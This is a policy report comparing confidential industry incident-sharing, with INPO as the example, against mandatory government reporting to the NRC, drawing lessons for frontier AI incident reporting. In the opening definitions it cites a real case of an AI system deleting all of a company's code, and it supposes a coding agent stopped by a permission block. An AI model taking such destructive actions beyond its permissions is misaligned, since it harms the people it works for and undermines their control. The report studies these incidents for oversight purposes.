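# Confidential industry channels and mandatory government incident reporting for frontier AI

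## What reporting is for, and why confidentiality and compulsion conflict

Incident reporting means that people who run a hazardous technology tell others when it has gone wrong or nearly has. Airlines, hospitals, railways and nuclear power stations all do it. In the United States, companies that operate nuclear reactors report the same plant events through two channels. They share them in a closed exchange run by the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and they file public reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, requires by law. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, now have early versions of both kinds of channel.

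Four terms need fixing first. An *incident* is an event in which a plant or an AI system caused harm or breached a safety limit. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 was one. An AI system's accidental deletion of all of a company's code was another, and it is among the cases that Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list. A *near miss* could have caused serious harm but did not, through luck or a late safeguard. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had one in 1977. An AI near miss might be a coding agent that issues the same delete command and runs into a permission block. (Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents too, and call an event with real damage a "harm event". Usage varies.)

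A *mandatory report* is one that a company must by law send to a government authority within a set time. Reactor operators send the NRC "licensee event reports", and frontier AI developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California under a 2025 state law, SB 53. By November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted mandatory reporting specifically for general-purpose AI, according to the conference version of the same paper, Wei and Heim (2026). A *confidential industry channel* is an exchange of reports among companies, run by a body of their own and closed to the public. INPO runs the nuclear industry's exchange, and the closest equivalent in AI is the exchange at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading AI companies founded.

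### From Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island

Both nuclear channels took their modern form after Three Mile Island, and a smaller event had foreshadowed that accident eighteen months earlier.

Babcock & Wilcox made the reactors at both plants. High pressure keeps the cooling water in these reactors liquid, and a tank called the pressuriser controls that pressure. A relief valve on top of the tank opens if the pressure climbs too high, and should then close. At Davis-Besse in September 1977 the valve stuck open. Water escaped and the pressure fell, yet the water level in the pressuriser rose. The operators apparently took the rising level to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, and they interfered with the emergency pumps that were forcing more in. Luckily, the plant was running at 9 per cent of full power, and after about 20 minutes the crew shut a second valve and stopped the leak.

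The report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission, describes in some detail what happened to the lesson. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in an internal memorandum that, at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the same event would have uncovered the reactor core. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none. In January 1978, an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also analysed the problem. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to answer him and never told its customers. The commission found that the company had also not told them that relief valves had stuck open nine times at its plants. An NRC inspector pressed the issue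 inside the agency for about five months without success, then bypassed his superiors and took it to two of the NRC's commissioners, whom he met one week before the accident.

On 28 March 1979 the valve stuck open at Three Mile Island's second reactor, in Pennsylvania. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. More than 100 alarms went off. The water level in the pressuriser rose, as it had at Davis-Besse, and the operators cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100. The leak went on for over two hours. The President's Commission estimated that the metal cladding failed on around 90 per cent of the fuel rods. Very little radioactivity got out, and the Commission expected a negligible effect on physical health. It put the cost at $1 billion to $1.86 billion even if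 the plant could be repaired, and the reactor never ran again.

Secrecy explains only part of this. Both the manufacturer and the NRC had investigated Davis-Besse, and an NRC publication had described the event under the heading "valve malfunction". But it left out that the operators had interrupted the emergency cooling, which was the one thing other operators needed to know. At Three Mile Island, analysts without nuclear backgrounds screened the reports from other plants, the summaries sometimes took months to circulate, and the training department gave one two-hour class a year on them. The Commission called the general failing a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised safety issues and sometimes studied them, but did not get the answers to those who most needed them.

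There was no shortage of mandatory reports either. Licensee event reports already existed in 1979, and the President's Commission described them as crucial to the NRC's inspection system. But it found that the inspection office had no formal way to review them and relied on individuals to remember events. The reports from Three Mile Island's second reactor had repeated omissions and weak analyses of what had failed. This may be partly because utilities and their suppliers often had a strong financial motive not to evaluate and report a problem, since a report could bring stricter rules and nobody knew which of them would have to pay.

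So the Commission recommended changes for both the regulator and the industry. The regulator should look for patterns in the reports, tell operators clearly what to send, and impose substantial penalties on those who failed to report new safety information. The industry should gather and analyse operating experience, meaning the lessons from events and equipment failures at working plants, and share it quickly with those it affected. The Commission suggested that INPO, which the utilities had just created, could do this work. The NRC had already approved a new office for analysing operating data in July 1979, three months before the Commission reported. NRC's *Task I.E*, the agency's record of its follow-up, also lists a June 1981 agreement to share evaluations with INPO and a new rule on licensee event reports in July 1983.

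### What a report can be for

The accident is also a good guide to how many different jobs a report can do, because nearly all of them went badly.

The simplest purpose of reporting is to warn others. A warning has to quickly reach the people who run similar equipment, but it doesn't have to name a culprit or give much detail. "Leave the emergency pumps on" would have been enough. Learning causes takes longer and requires somebody to say what the crew believed, which instrument misled them and what they did wrong. People are slow to write such things down if the record can be used against them.

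To hold a company to account, a report must name the company, provide evidence, and reach someone with the power to act. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had that power but used it weakly. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in early 1979 that the NRC had treated continuing violations as single ones, taken too long to impose penalties, and sometimes reduced them to protect the company's finances.

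Informing the public is another, separate purpose of reporting, and it depends on whether people believe the source. Three Mile Island's operator, Metropolitan Edison, was slow to confirm bad news during the first three days of the accident and lost credibility with officials and reporters. Babcock & Wilcox decided to say nothing, even when its own people thought others were giving the public false information.

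Reporting also helps officials respond during an emergency. Reports for this purpose can be rough and incomplete as long as they arrive in time. In a separate statement, Bruce Babbitt, a member of the Commission and then governor of Arizona, wrote that the evidence suggested company technicians had understood within hours that the core had been uncovered. Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor met with the company that same afternoon but did not learn of it, and state and federal officials had to consider an evacuation without knowing the most important fact.

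The AI industry has its own way of dividing the field. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a May workshop at the US standards agency NIST, separates three activities:

- *Information sharing* is a continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It runs in several directions, and its purpose is collective learning and prevention.
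- *Incident reporting* is a formal notice to a government body that a qualifying incident has occurred. It runs one way, usually from company to authority, within a fixed period after the event, and its purpose is oversight.
- *Incident response* is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, in real time, by the company's own teams together with the parties affected.

The distinction is useful because people often treat a new reporting law as if it gave someone the ability to respond, a mistake the Forum warns against. Its slides also advise against designing sharing arrangements that inadvertently trigger reporting duties. That advice is sensible as far as it goes, but the Forum has its own sharing arrangement to protect and takes no part in mandatory reporting. None of the three activities is meant to inform the public. The report that Pennsylvania's officials lacked in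 1979, one made to government *during* the event, also fits the scheme poorly, because it falls somewhere between the Forum's "reporting" and its "response".

### Why one channel serves these purposes badly

Wei and Heim found that systems aimed at both learning and accountability are rare. A single channel could in principle serve every purpose, but these two goals tend to call for opposite designs. If a report can lead to a fine, a company has reason to send fewer reports and to have lawyers write the ones it sends. Keeping reports within the industry lets the company describe its mistakes freely, but then nobody outside can ask why it made them or whether it fixed them.

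A change in Danish aviation was close to an experiment on what happens when incident reports lose their confidentiality. Pilots filed occurrence reports with the civil aviation authority, and in 1997 the country's freedom-of-information act forced the authority to disclose their contents. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors, records that operators protested, accident investigators stopped passing on supplementary information, and the number of reports in 1998 was half the 1996 number.

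In 2001, the Danish parliament made reporting mandatory, barred the aviation authority from disclosing reports, and barred prosecution of people based on what they had reported. Over the next two years, reports of flight occurrences rose by more than 75 per cent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

These are before-and-after counts from the authority that ran the scheme, so they call for some caution. The reporting duty, secrecy and immunity all arrived together in 2001, so the counts can't show how much each contributed. The size of the recovery is also uncertain. If flight reports had halved along with the total and stayed there until 2001, a 75 per cent rise would bring them back to only about 88 per cent of the 1996 level (0.5 × 1.75). There is stronger evidence that disclosure reduced reporting,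 because the drop was steep, the timing fits, and people who work with such systems elsewhere describe the same thing. According to Moxon's account for the aviation news service FlightGlobal, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, blamed prosecution for a "don't get caught" culture in which few people report.

Lost candour matters most for near misses, which make up most of the incidents available to learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. Outsiders will usually hear of a death or an explosion whatever the reporting rules are, but they may not hear of a near miss unless one of the few people who saw it reports it.

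Other evidence supports compulsion. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of American state laws that require companies to report cybersecurity breaches to the state attorney general. Under these laws, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 per cent on average, possibly because the duty to report deterred careless practice. Companies may also volunteer little without such a duty. Babcock & Wilcox knew about nine stuck valves and two engineers' warnings, and told its customers none of this. But compulsion helps only if the authority acts on what it receives. The NRC had also investigated Davis-Besse and had received the Tennessee Valley engineer's analysis, and it did not warn the utilities either.

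### Seven questions to ask of any channel

Wei and Heim, of the research institute RAND and the AI governance research centre GovAI, reviewed reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power and aviation to pesticides and dams. They describe each system along seven dimensions. The table lists each dimension as a question, with the Danish scheme as a worked example.

| Dimension | Question | Options | Denmark after 2001 |
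|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | What is the channel for? | Safety learning; accountability | Safety learning |
| Actors | Who reports, and to whom? | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | People in aviation, to the civil aviation authority |
| Type of incident | What sort of event? | Safety, security, rights | Safety |
| Level of risk materialisation | How close to harm must it come? | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm event | Occurrences short of an accident |
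| Enforcement | Must they report? | Voluntary; mandatory | Mandatory |
| Anonymity | Who learns the reporter's identity? | Open, confidential, anonymous | Confidential |
| Post-reporting actions | What does the recipient do next? | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Analysis, safety campaigns and anonymised annual summaries; no prosecution based on the report |

A *hazard* is a flaw in the system itself, and it becomes a *situation* when the system encounters outside conditions that could trigger the flaw. In a *confidential* channel, the recipient knows who sent the report and keeps the sender's identity secret, whereas in an *anonymous* channel only the reporter knows it.

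Reporting can be both compulsory and confidential. Denmark chose "mandatory" in the enforcement row and "confidential" in the anonymity row. In exchange, as the last row shows, the authority gave up prosecuting on the basis of a report and the public gave up access to it.

Denmark gave up much less by promising immunity than an AI regulator would. Its promise protected individual pilots and controllers, and it covered only events that had stopped short of an accident. Under an AI law, the reporter is usually the company that built the system, which is also the party a regulator most needs to hold responsible. Removing names would also protect AI companies less. Denmark had more than 6,000 licence holders among whom a reporter could go unidentified, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a competitor who reads an anonymized account of a failed safeguard could often guess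 whose it was.

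## INPO: how nuclear operators share operating experience in confidence

American nuclear power is also a small industry. INPO has only 22 member companies, and an engineer at one of them who reads about a failure elsewhere can probably often guess whose plant it was. The companies have still reported to each other for more than forty years, so anonymity can't be the main reason they do. INPO instead has rules about what members may do with each other's information, and a membership that no company can comfortably leave.

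INPO is a non-profit corporation with about 375 staff, some of them on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. Its budget is about $110 million a year, mostly from members' dues, and chief executives of the utilities sit on its board. It has no legal powers. The NRC checks whether plants comply with federal rules, while INPO sets "standards of excellence" that go beyond those rules and presses its members to meet them. In January 2025, INPO described how it does this in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

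### One fault's way through the system

Suppose a scrap of loose metal gets into a reactor's cooling water, rubs against a fuel rod and wears through its cladding. Some radioactivity leaks into the water. Nobody is hurt, and the plant may well keep running.

The plant's staff record the failure in INPO's database, the Industry Reporting and Information System (IRIS), where other members can read it. For the most urgent events, they must share a tentative record within six business days of discovery. They have roughly a month to share a tentative record for the next category, and 90 days to share a complete record for routine events. Tentative records are useful because a plant can often describe a failure long before it knows the cause.

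INPO's staff then screen the report, tag it and judge how significant it is. The system was originally meant to centralize this work. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required every utility to screen events across the industry for any that applied to its own plants. The NRC's *Use of INPO See-in Program (Generic Letter No. 82-04)* (1982), a letter to the companies that ran or were building reactors, put the number at several thousand event reports a year from American plants alone. The letter encouraged utilities to let INPO do the initial screening, though each utility still had to act on what INPO sent back.

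A single leaking rod might not get much further on its own, but INPO's analysts also look for patterns across event records, equipment failures, performance data and the reports that plants send to the NRC. Fuel failures got their attention, and in 2017 and 2018 INPO sent small teams to plants where rods had recently failed. Each team had one INPO fuel specialist and two people from the industry, and recorded the causes of the failures and what the plant was doing about them. INPO sent its members a trend report in mid-2018, and in 2019 it issued a notice that set a new industry standard for eliminating fuel failures caused by debris.

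INPO calls these notices INPO Event Reports and grades them from 1 to 4. The fuel notice was a Level 2.

| Grade | What the notice contains | What members must do |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Recommended actions after a significant event, a critically important issue or an adverse trend | Comply: the recommendations become an industry standard |
| Level 2 | An area of concern that applies broadly and matters for safety or reliability, even if no single event was significant | Comply, as with Level 1 |
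| Level 3 | News of an important event and its lessons, without recommendations | Review it and act where appropriate |
| Level 4 | Analysis of a notable trend, without recommendations | Review it and act where appropriate |

INPO's top grades of notice can cover how people work as well as equipment failures. In 2014, for example, INPO issued a Level 1 notice called "Integrated Risk—Healthy Technical Conscience" after a series of engineering events.

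In the last step, INPO teams visit each plant about every two years and check whether its response to Level 1 and Level 2 recommendations has worked. They also assess how well the plant uses other plants' experience in general. The visits alternate between a full peer review to the standards of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, historically with 18 to 25 experts, and a visit by a team that can be as small as four if the plant is doing well. These visits are the industry's most direct remedy for the lack of "closure" that the President's Commission found after Three Mile Island.

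### From SEE-IN to IRIS

In 1982 the NRC endorsed INPO's Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN), which collected and screened events. That January INPO also took over a separate database of component failures, the Nuclear Plant Reliability Data System, which soon held engineering data on 6,000 to 7,000 components at each of 78 reactors. A later database, the Equipment Performance and Information Exchange (EPIX), has records from 1997 onwards. By 2014 INPO had renamed it the Consolidated Event System, and it is now called IRIS. The NRC's *Reliability and Availability Data System (RADS)*, which draws on these records, is open only to NRC staff and to reactor operators that belong to INPO, because the data are proprietary. INPO now runs the screening and the notices as the Operating Experience Program. It is also testing an AI tool that searches IRIS together with other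 industry documents, according to Austin's *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (2026).

Outsiders can rarely count the events in IRIS. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026), a government-sponsored study, looked for failures of digital control equipment both there and in the public licensee event reports. One cause category in IRIS contained 2,104 events from 1997 to 2023, of which 636 were potentially digital failures. The 1,580 public reports from 2016 to 2023 included 43 on digital failures, or about five a year, compared with 19 to 37 in a typical year in IRIS. The two searches used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but the confidential channel seems to have picked up several times as many failures.

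The same study found that IRIS had no known cause on record for 88.5 per cent of events involving hardware and 61.2 per cent of those involving software. There were fewer public reports, but they contained more information about causes and consequences. These findings count against the argument that confidentiality makes people explain their mistakes. The most likely reason for the missing causes is that most of the IRIS events were minor. Over half involved radiation monitors or plant process computers, and a plant has little reason to spend weeks finding out why a monitoring computer froze. The confidential channel is therefore good at collecting the small faults an analyst needs to spot a trend, but its records are not necessarily candid.

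### Why a company tells its rivals

The best-known explanation, from Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), is that Three Mile Island changed how the utilities saw one another. Industry officials told Rees that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident. Afterwards the utilities could see that one badly run plant might turn the public and the government against all of them, so every company had a stake in how the others ran their reactors. Rees calls the result "communitarian regulation", but he also records a less noble motive, which was to avoid stricter regulation by the NRC.

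Sharing was easier because the companies were not really rivals. In 1979 most American utilities sold electricity in their own territories, and INPO's chapter in the NRC report says that even now they compete only "in certain locales". Electricity from one reactor is also much like electricity from another, so a report about a broken valve gives a competitor almost nothing to exploit. In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling recommended that oil companies set up a safety institute modelled on INPO, but it expected competition to be an obstacle. Drilling companies, it said, use more varied technology, might not want competitors to see it, and would need assurance that cooperating did not break antitrust law. Frontier AI developers look more like oil companies than utilities in this respect.

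INPO's own rules forbid members from passing its reports to anyone outside their organisations. INPO expects members to use the information to improve their plants, not to gain a commercial advantage. They are also supposed to keep its documents out of lawsuits. When a visiting team brings back a lesson useful to other plants, INPO removes the site's name before posting the lesson on its private website. INPO keeps some information out of general circulation, including the detailed results of each plant's evaluation and information about individual employees.

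Every company licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO continuously. This makes the exchange of operating experience larger, and also fairer, because no company can read about the others' failures while hiding its own.

None of this would do much about a company that joined, paid its dues and reported as little as possible. For that, INPO relies on embarrassing chief executives in front of their peers. It holds a conference for them each year, usually in November. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, INPO's president meets privately with only the utilities' chief executives and reveals the grade of every plant site, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At the dinner, in front of all the guests, INPO names and congratulates only the plants with a 1. Around 2010, about 40 per cent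 of sites had a 1, another 40 to 50 per cent had a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or a 4. No site had received a 5, the grade that leads to a shutdown, since the late 1980s.

The grades come more from evaluation visits than from event reports, but they also support reporting. Evaluators assess how well a plant takes part in the exchange of operating experience. A plant that did not report its failures would also have to hide them from a team that spent two weeks on the site and included engineers from other plants.

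INPO took some years to acquire this authority. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The company's answers did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and more letters. Eventually the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The company wrote a recovery plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The commission credits Peach Bottom with making the industry take INPO seriously, which seems right. But INPO had been complaining since 1984, and the executives lost their jobs only after the NRC had shut the plant down.

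When INPO formally sanctions a member, its chief executive first talks to the member's chief executive. INPO then goes to the member's board of directors, and the last step is suspension. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO, in its first 15 years, persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay starting them until they had fixed particular safety problems.

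Suspension would be serious mainly because of insurance. Plant owners insure against damage at their own sites through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an industry-owned mutual company. Members have authorised INPO to give NEIL their evaluation reports, and plants with better grades pay lower premiums. According to the commission, NEIL also requires plant owners to be active members of INPO. An owner that left would have to show NEIL how it would arrange equivalent oversight, and NEIL's board would quickly discuss ending its cover. As of 2011 no owner had tried to leave. INPO membership is therefore close to compulsory in practice, although it is legally voluntary.

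### The evidence that it works

American plants run far better than they did in 1979. The median plant now has a capability factor above 93 per cent, meaning roughly that it could produce that share of its maximum output. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accident rates are near their lowest ever, and emergency shutdowns are much rarer than in the 1980s. Rees, writing before much of this improvement, judged the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. The Deepwater Horizon commission concluded a little more cautiously that INPO "does appear to have helped".

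That care is justified because several things changed at once. The NRC was reforming its own use of event reports in the same years. Deregulation of electricity markets later made unplanned outages more expensive for many owners. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho 2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Companies therefore had plenty of reasons to run their reactors more reliably, whether or not INPO asked them to. Universal membership strengthens the exchange but also makes it very hard to evaluate, because there are no American plants outside INPO for comparison.

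Camacho mentions a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This is useful support, but any such model depends on an assumption about how the plants would have performed without INPO, which nobody observed.

INPO says that its 2014 notice on engineering began to improve performance immediately, and that a later notice reversed a bad trend in operations. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because INPO issues its strongest notices when results are unusually bad, and unusually bad results tend to improve anyway.

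INPO's work on main generators is a slightly better test. Generator failures that interrupted production or prolonged an outage doubled between 1999 and 2003, and in 2004 INPO began sending teams to review how plants maintained their generators. Performance improved, and INPO suspended the visits. By 2016 there were enough new problems with the generators' supporting systems that INPO started monitoring them again. This pattern is what one would expect if the visits helped, but it happened only once, and the later problems may have had different causes.

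INPO's record also includes failures. The near-disaster at Davis-Besse in 2002 came more than twenty years after INPO's founding. The industry later set out to halve the number of consequential events from their 2021 level, which INPO admits is "proving to be challenging". Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years. INPO traced much of the rise to four plant systems and asked head offices and equipment suppliers, as well as the plants, to take corrective action. This at least shows the value of pooling data, since the pattern would not have been visible in any single plant's data.

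INPO probably improved safety, but the size of its contribution is unknown. The evidence for the reporting exchange is weaker because it has always operated alongside inspections, grades, training and insurance. An industry that adopted only the database would be relying on the part of INPO's system with the least evidence of improving safety.

### The secrecy objection

Critics say that the public has to take all this on trust. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long monitored reactor safety, has faulted INPO for inspecting some plants with too little rigour and scepticism. It has also asked whether an industry-funded body can judge the industry impartially. Outsiders can't easily assess these criticisms because the evaluations that would settle them are confidential. Campaigners sued for INPO documents and lost. Even Rees got his material without INPO's cooperation,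 by using the Freedom of Information Act to obtain INPO papers from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a member that is also a federal agency.

INPO replies that its evaluations depend on frank conversations with plant staff, who will be frank only if they trust INPO to use what they say privately and constructively. It argues that if outsiders misused its reports, members would tell it less and it would find it harder to name weaknesses candidly. Denmark's experience with pilots' reports supports this argument.

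A control-room operator who describes a mistake needs protection, but that does not justify everything INPO keeps private. An annual count of the plants at each grade seems unlikely to deter that operator, and the Deepwater Horizon commission printed roughly those figures in 2011. Leading figures in the industry suggested publishing such counts early on. The Sillin Report, a review that the utilities commissioned in 1985, proposed that INPO publish the number of plants above and below its standard, and name both the excellent plants and those needing special attention. The industry reportedly accepted every recommendation except that one. In 1992 the National Research Council also called for naming chronic poor performers.

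Naming the worst plants is harder to justify than publishing totals. A chief executive who expected a bad grade to be published would have good reason to send lawyers to argue with the evaluators, and the visits could come to resemble the regulator's inspections. A utility can disclose its own results, however, and the findings on Energy Northwest's Columbia plant in Washington state became public after a poor rating in 2010.

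### The companies that have not joined

INPO developed around large reactors and the utilities that own them. Dozens of companies now want to build smaller, newly designed reactors, often with money and people from the technology industry, and some hope to run the plants themselves. In April 2026, Camacho reported for E&E News that of nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one, Natura Resources, was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

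This does not yet break INPO's record of universal membership, which covers companies licensed to operate or build commercial plants. Several of the nine may also join later. Oklo said it hoped to join the supplier programme as early as 2026, and Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might take part in INPO's programmes but did not commit to it. The other four either did not reply or did not say whether they would join. At the time, INPO had 11 reactor vendors in the supplier programme, had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and was in early talks with another five. INPO said the few it had not spoken to included some of those in the pilot.

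The companies' hesitation is understandable. An adviser to Aalo said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework before the NRC had settled how it would oversee very small commercial reactors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said more bluntly that these companies are businesses and will question anything that does not add directly to their profits. Established utilities have seen INPO's work reduce their shutdowns, but a start-up that has never run a reactor sees mainly the cost, and it did not live through Three Mile Island. Insurers may put some pressure on start-ups, since they consult INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

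Meanwhile, the government is relying more on the industry's own arrangements. The chair of the NRC, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and has defended plans for fewer NRC inspections by arguing that the industry has a strong safety culture. That argument is reasonable for a utility that INPO has evaluated for decades, but much weaker for a new company that INPO has never evaluated and that may have the most surprises to report from its first reactor.

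## The NRC: event reports that reactor licensees must file

INPO membership is voluntary, but a company that operates a licensed commercial reactor must report to the NRC. Two federal regulations contain most of the reporting requirements. Under 10 CFR 50.72, the operator notifies the NRC within hours of an event, usually by telephone. Under 10 CFR 50.73, it sends a written licensee event report, normally within 60 days. Many events require both the notification and the written report.

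Both rules date from the summer of 1983, when the NRC replaced the separate definitions of "reportable occurrence" in individual plants' licences with a single national list.

### The telephone call

The operator calls the NRC's operations centre on a dedicated line. The deadline depends on the event. The main deadlines below come from eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, the government's online text of the rule. "Technical specifications" are the operating limits in a plant's licence.

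| Deadline | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Immediately after calling state or local agencies, and within one hour | The operator has declared an emergency |
| One hour | The crew has departed from the technical specifications because an emergency required it |
| Four hours | The plant has begun a shutdown that its technical specifications require; the reactor's protection system has shut it down unexpectedly; emergency cooling water has entered the reactor, or should have; the company plans a press release or has told another agency about a safety matter |
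| Eight hours | A main safety barrier has seriously degraded; a fault could have stopped a safety system from working; a contaminated person has gone to an outside hospital; the plant has lost much of its ability to assess an emergency or communicate during one |

These are outer limits, and the operator must call sooner if it practically can.

A single call would not have helped Pennsylvania's officials much in 1979, because the company's understanding of the accident kept changing. The rule therefore requires further calls while an event continues. The operator must immediately report worsening conditions, the results of its own assessments, and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". It must keep a line open if the NRC asks. In all but the lowest class of emergency, it must also switch on a data link from the plant to the NRC within an hour.

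That duty to report confusion is unusual. Most reporting rules require a company to report what it knows, which gives it a reason to wait until it knows more. At Three Mile Island, the most useful early report might have been that the instrument readings made no sense.

### The written report

The 60 days for a licensee event report start when the plant discovers the event, which may be long after it happened. The rule generally covers events from the three years before discovery, whatever the reactor's power level at the time. According to eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, the operator must report when, among other things:

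- the plant completed a shutdown that its technical specifications required, or ran in a way that they prohibited;
- a main safety barrier seriously degraded;
- an emergency system started, whether automatically or because somebody started it;
- a fault could have prevented a safety system from doing its job;
- one cause disabled two supposedly independent sets of safety equipment;
- a storm, fire, gas leak or similar hazard threatened the plant's safety or seriously hampered its staff;
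- the plant released radioactive material at more than 20 times the applicable concentration limit, averaged over an hour.

Many of these events are near misses. Suppose a test shows that a wrongly closed valve would have blocked both of a plant's emergency cooling pumps. Nothing has leaked and nobody needed the pumps, but the operator must call the NRC within eight hours and then write a report. If engineers instead work out that the valve was closed last spring and that somebody has since opened it, the operator must still write the report, but the eight-hour trigger for lost safety functions does not apply because it covers only faults that exist at the time of discovery.

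However, if one pump fails while its twin in the same system could have done the job, the operator need not report it as a possible loss of the safety function. This exception keeps many routine breakdowns out of the public record, though some will qualify under another trigger. It also helps explain why INPO's database holds so many more small failures.

The report must include a narrative clear enough for a reader who knows nuclear plants but not this one. In it, the operator must describe the plant's condition before the event, when things happened, and how the staff found each failure. The operator must also name the manufacturer and model of each component that failed, so that other plants can check whether they have one. The operator must give the cause of each failure or human error "if known", and describe the circumstances behind any root cause that involved human performance. The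 report must also assess the safety consequences, including what backup equipment was available, and cover corrective actions and earlier similar events at the plant. The NRC can require more information in writing if the event was unusually complex.

The report includes the name and telephone number of someone who can answer questions, but the rule does not require the names of the people who made the mistake.

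### One storm, from the control room to the public record

On 10 August 2020 a derecho, a fast-moving line of violent windstorms, crossed Iowa and cut the Duane Arnold nuclear plant off from the electricity grid. The reactor shut down automatically, but it still needed cooling because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. The plant's diesel generators started and powered the safety equipment. Debris then clogged a strainer in one of the water systems that cool the generators, and operators had to bypass the strainer. Grid power came back the next day.

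The crew declared an "unusual event", the lowest of the NRC's four emergency classes, and so had one hour to notify the NRC. The NRC generally publishes these notifications on its website within about a working day, so anyone could soon read a short account of the storm.

The automatic shutdown and the starting of the generators also each required a written report, due by 9 October, 60 days after the storm. The company filed it as report 2020-001, the plant's first of the year, and it went into the NRC's public document library. The NRC lists licensee event reports among the records it routinely releases.

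By then the owner had decided not to restart the plant. It had already planned to retire Duane Arnold that autumn, and on 24 August it concluded that repairing the storm-damaged cooling towers wasn't worthwhile. (It has since changed its mind and aims to return the plant to service around 2029.) The lessons were useful mainly to other plants in the meantime, and in 2021 the NRC sent them an information notice about the storm.

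### What the NRC does with a report

The NRC keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant, and they often know about an event before the written report arrives. They later compare the report with what they saw and check whether the company has fixed the problem. After a serious event, the agency can send a special team.

The NRC also warns other operators. Its information notices, like the one on the derecho, describe an event and let each plant decide what to do, much as INPO's lower-grade notices do. The NRC can require a written answer to a bulletin or a generic letter.

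An NRC bulletin led indirectly to the most alarming discovery at an American reactor since Three Mile Island. In early 2001 the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in nozzles that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. The NRC issued the bulletin that August, asking operators of similar reactors what they had done to look for such cracks. Its staff wanted Davis-Besse inspected by the end of the year but accepted a delay until February 2002. In March, workers repairing a nozzle there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel liner less than a centimetre thick still held back the reactor's cooling water at that spot.

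So a report from one plant helped prevent an accident at another, although it took a year and the NRC had agreed to part of the delay.

In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million against Davis-Besse's operator, the largest the agency had proposed up to then. The violations included giving the NRC incomplete and inaccurate information. Most cases have much milder outcomes. When a plant finds a minor violation itself and puts it into its own repair programme, the NRC usually records the violation without a fine. Failing to file a required report is a separate violation. These rules give companies some reason to be open about small problems, but they are not a safe harbour, since the NRC can begin enforcement based on what a report contains.

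### Measuring how close it came

Inspectors judge whether a plant broke the rules. Analysts in the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which the NRC has run since 1979, estimate how close an event came to damaging the reactor core. They screen the licensee event reports and run the worrying events through a computer model of the plant. They mark whatever failed in the event as failed in the model, then calculate the probability that enough of the remaining equipment and human actions would also have failed for the core to be damaged.

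An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and as a "significant precursor" if it is at least one in a thousand (10⁻³).

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a storm cuts off grid power to a plant with two diesel generators. Each generator has a 5 per cent chance of failing, and if both fail, the crew has a 30 per cent chance of not restoring power or cooling in time. The probability of core damage is then 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.00075. Real models include many more paths to an accident and account for shared causes of failure, such as debris that blocks the cooling water to both generators.

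The NRC's analysts estimated the chance of core damage from the Duane Arnold event at about 8 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 1,250. That was 800 times the threshold for a precursor and just below the threshold for a significant precursor. For Davis-Besse's corroded lid, together with other faults at the plant, they estimated about 6 × 10⁻³, or one in 170. Neither event released a dangerous amount of radioactivity, so a ranking by harm caused would have put both near the bottom.

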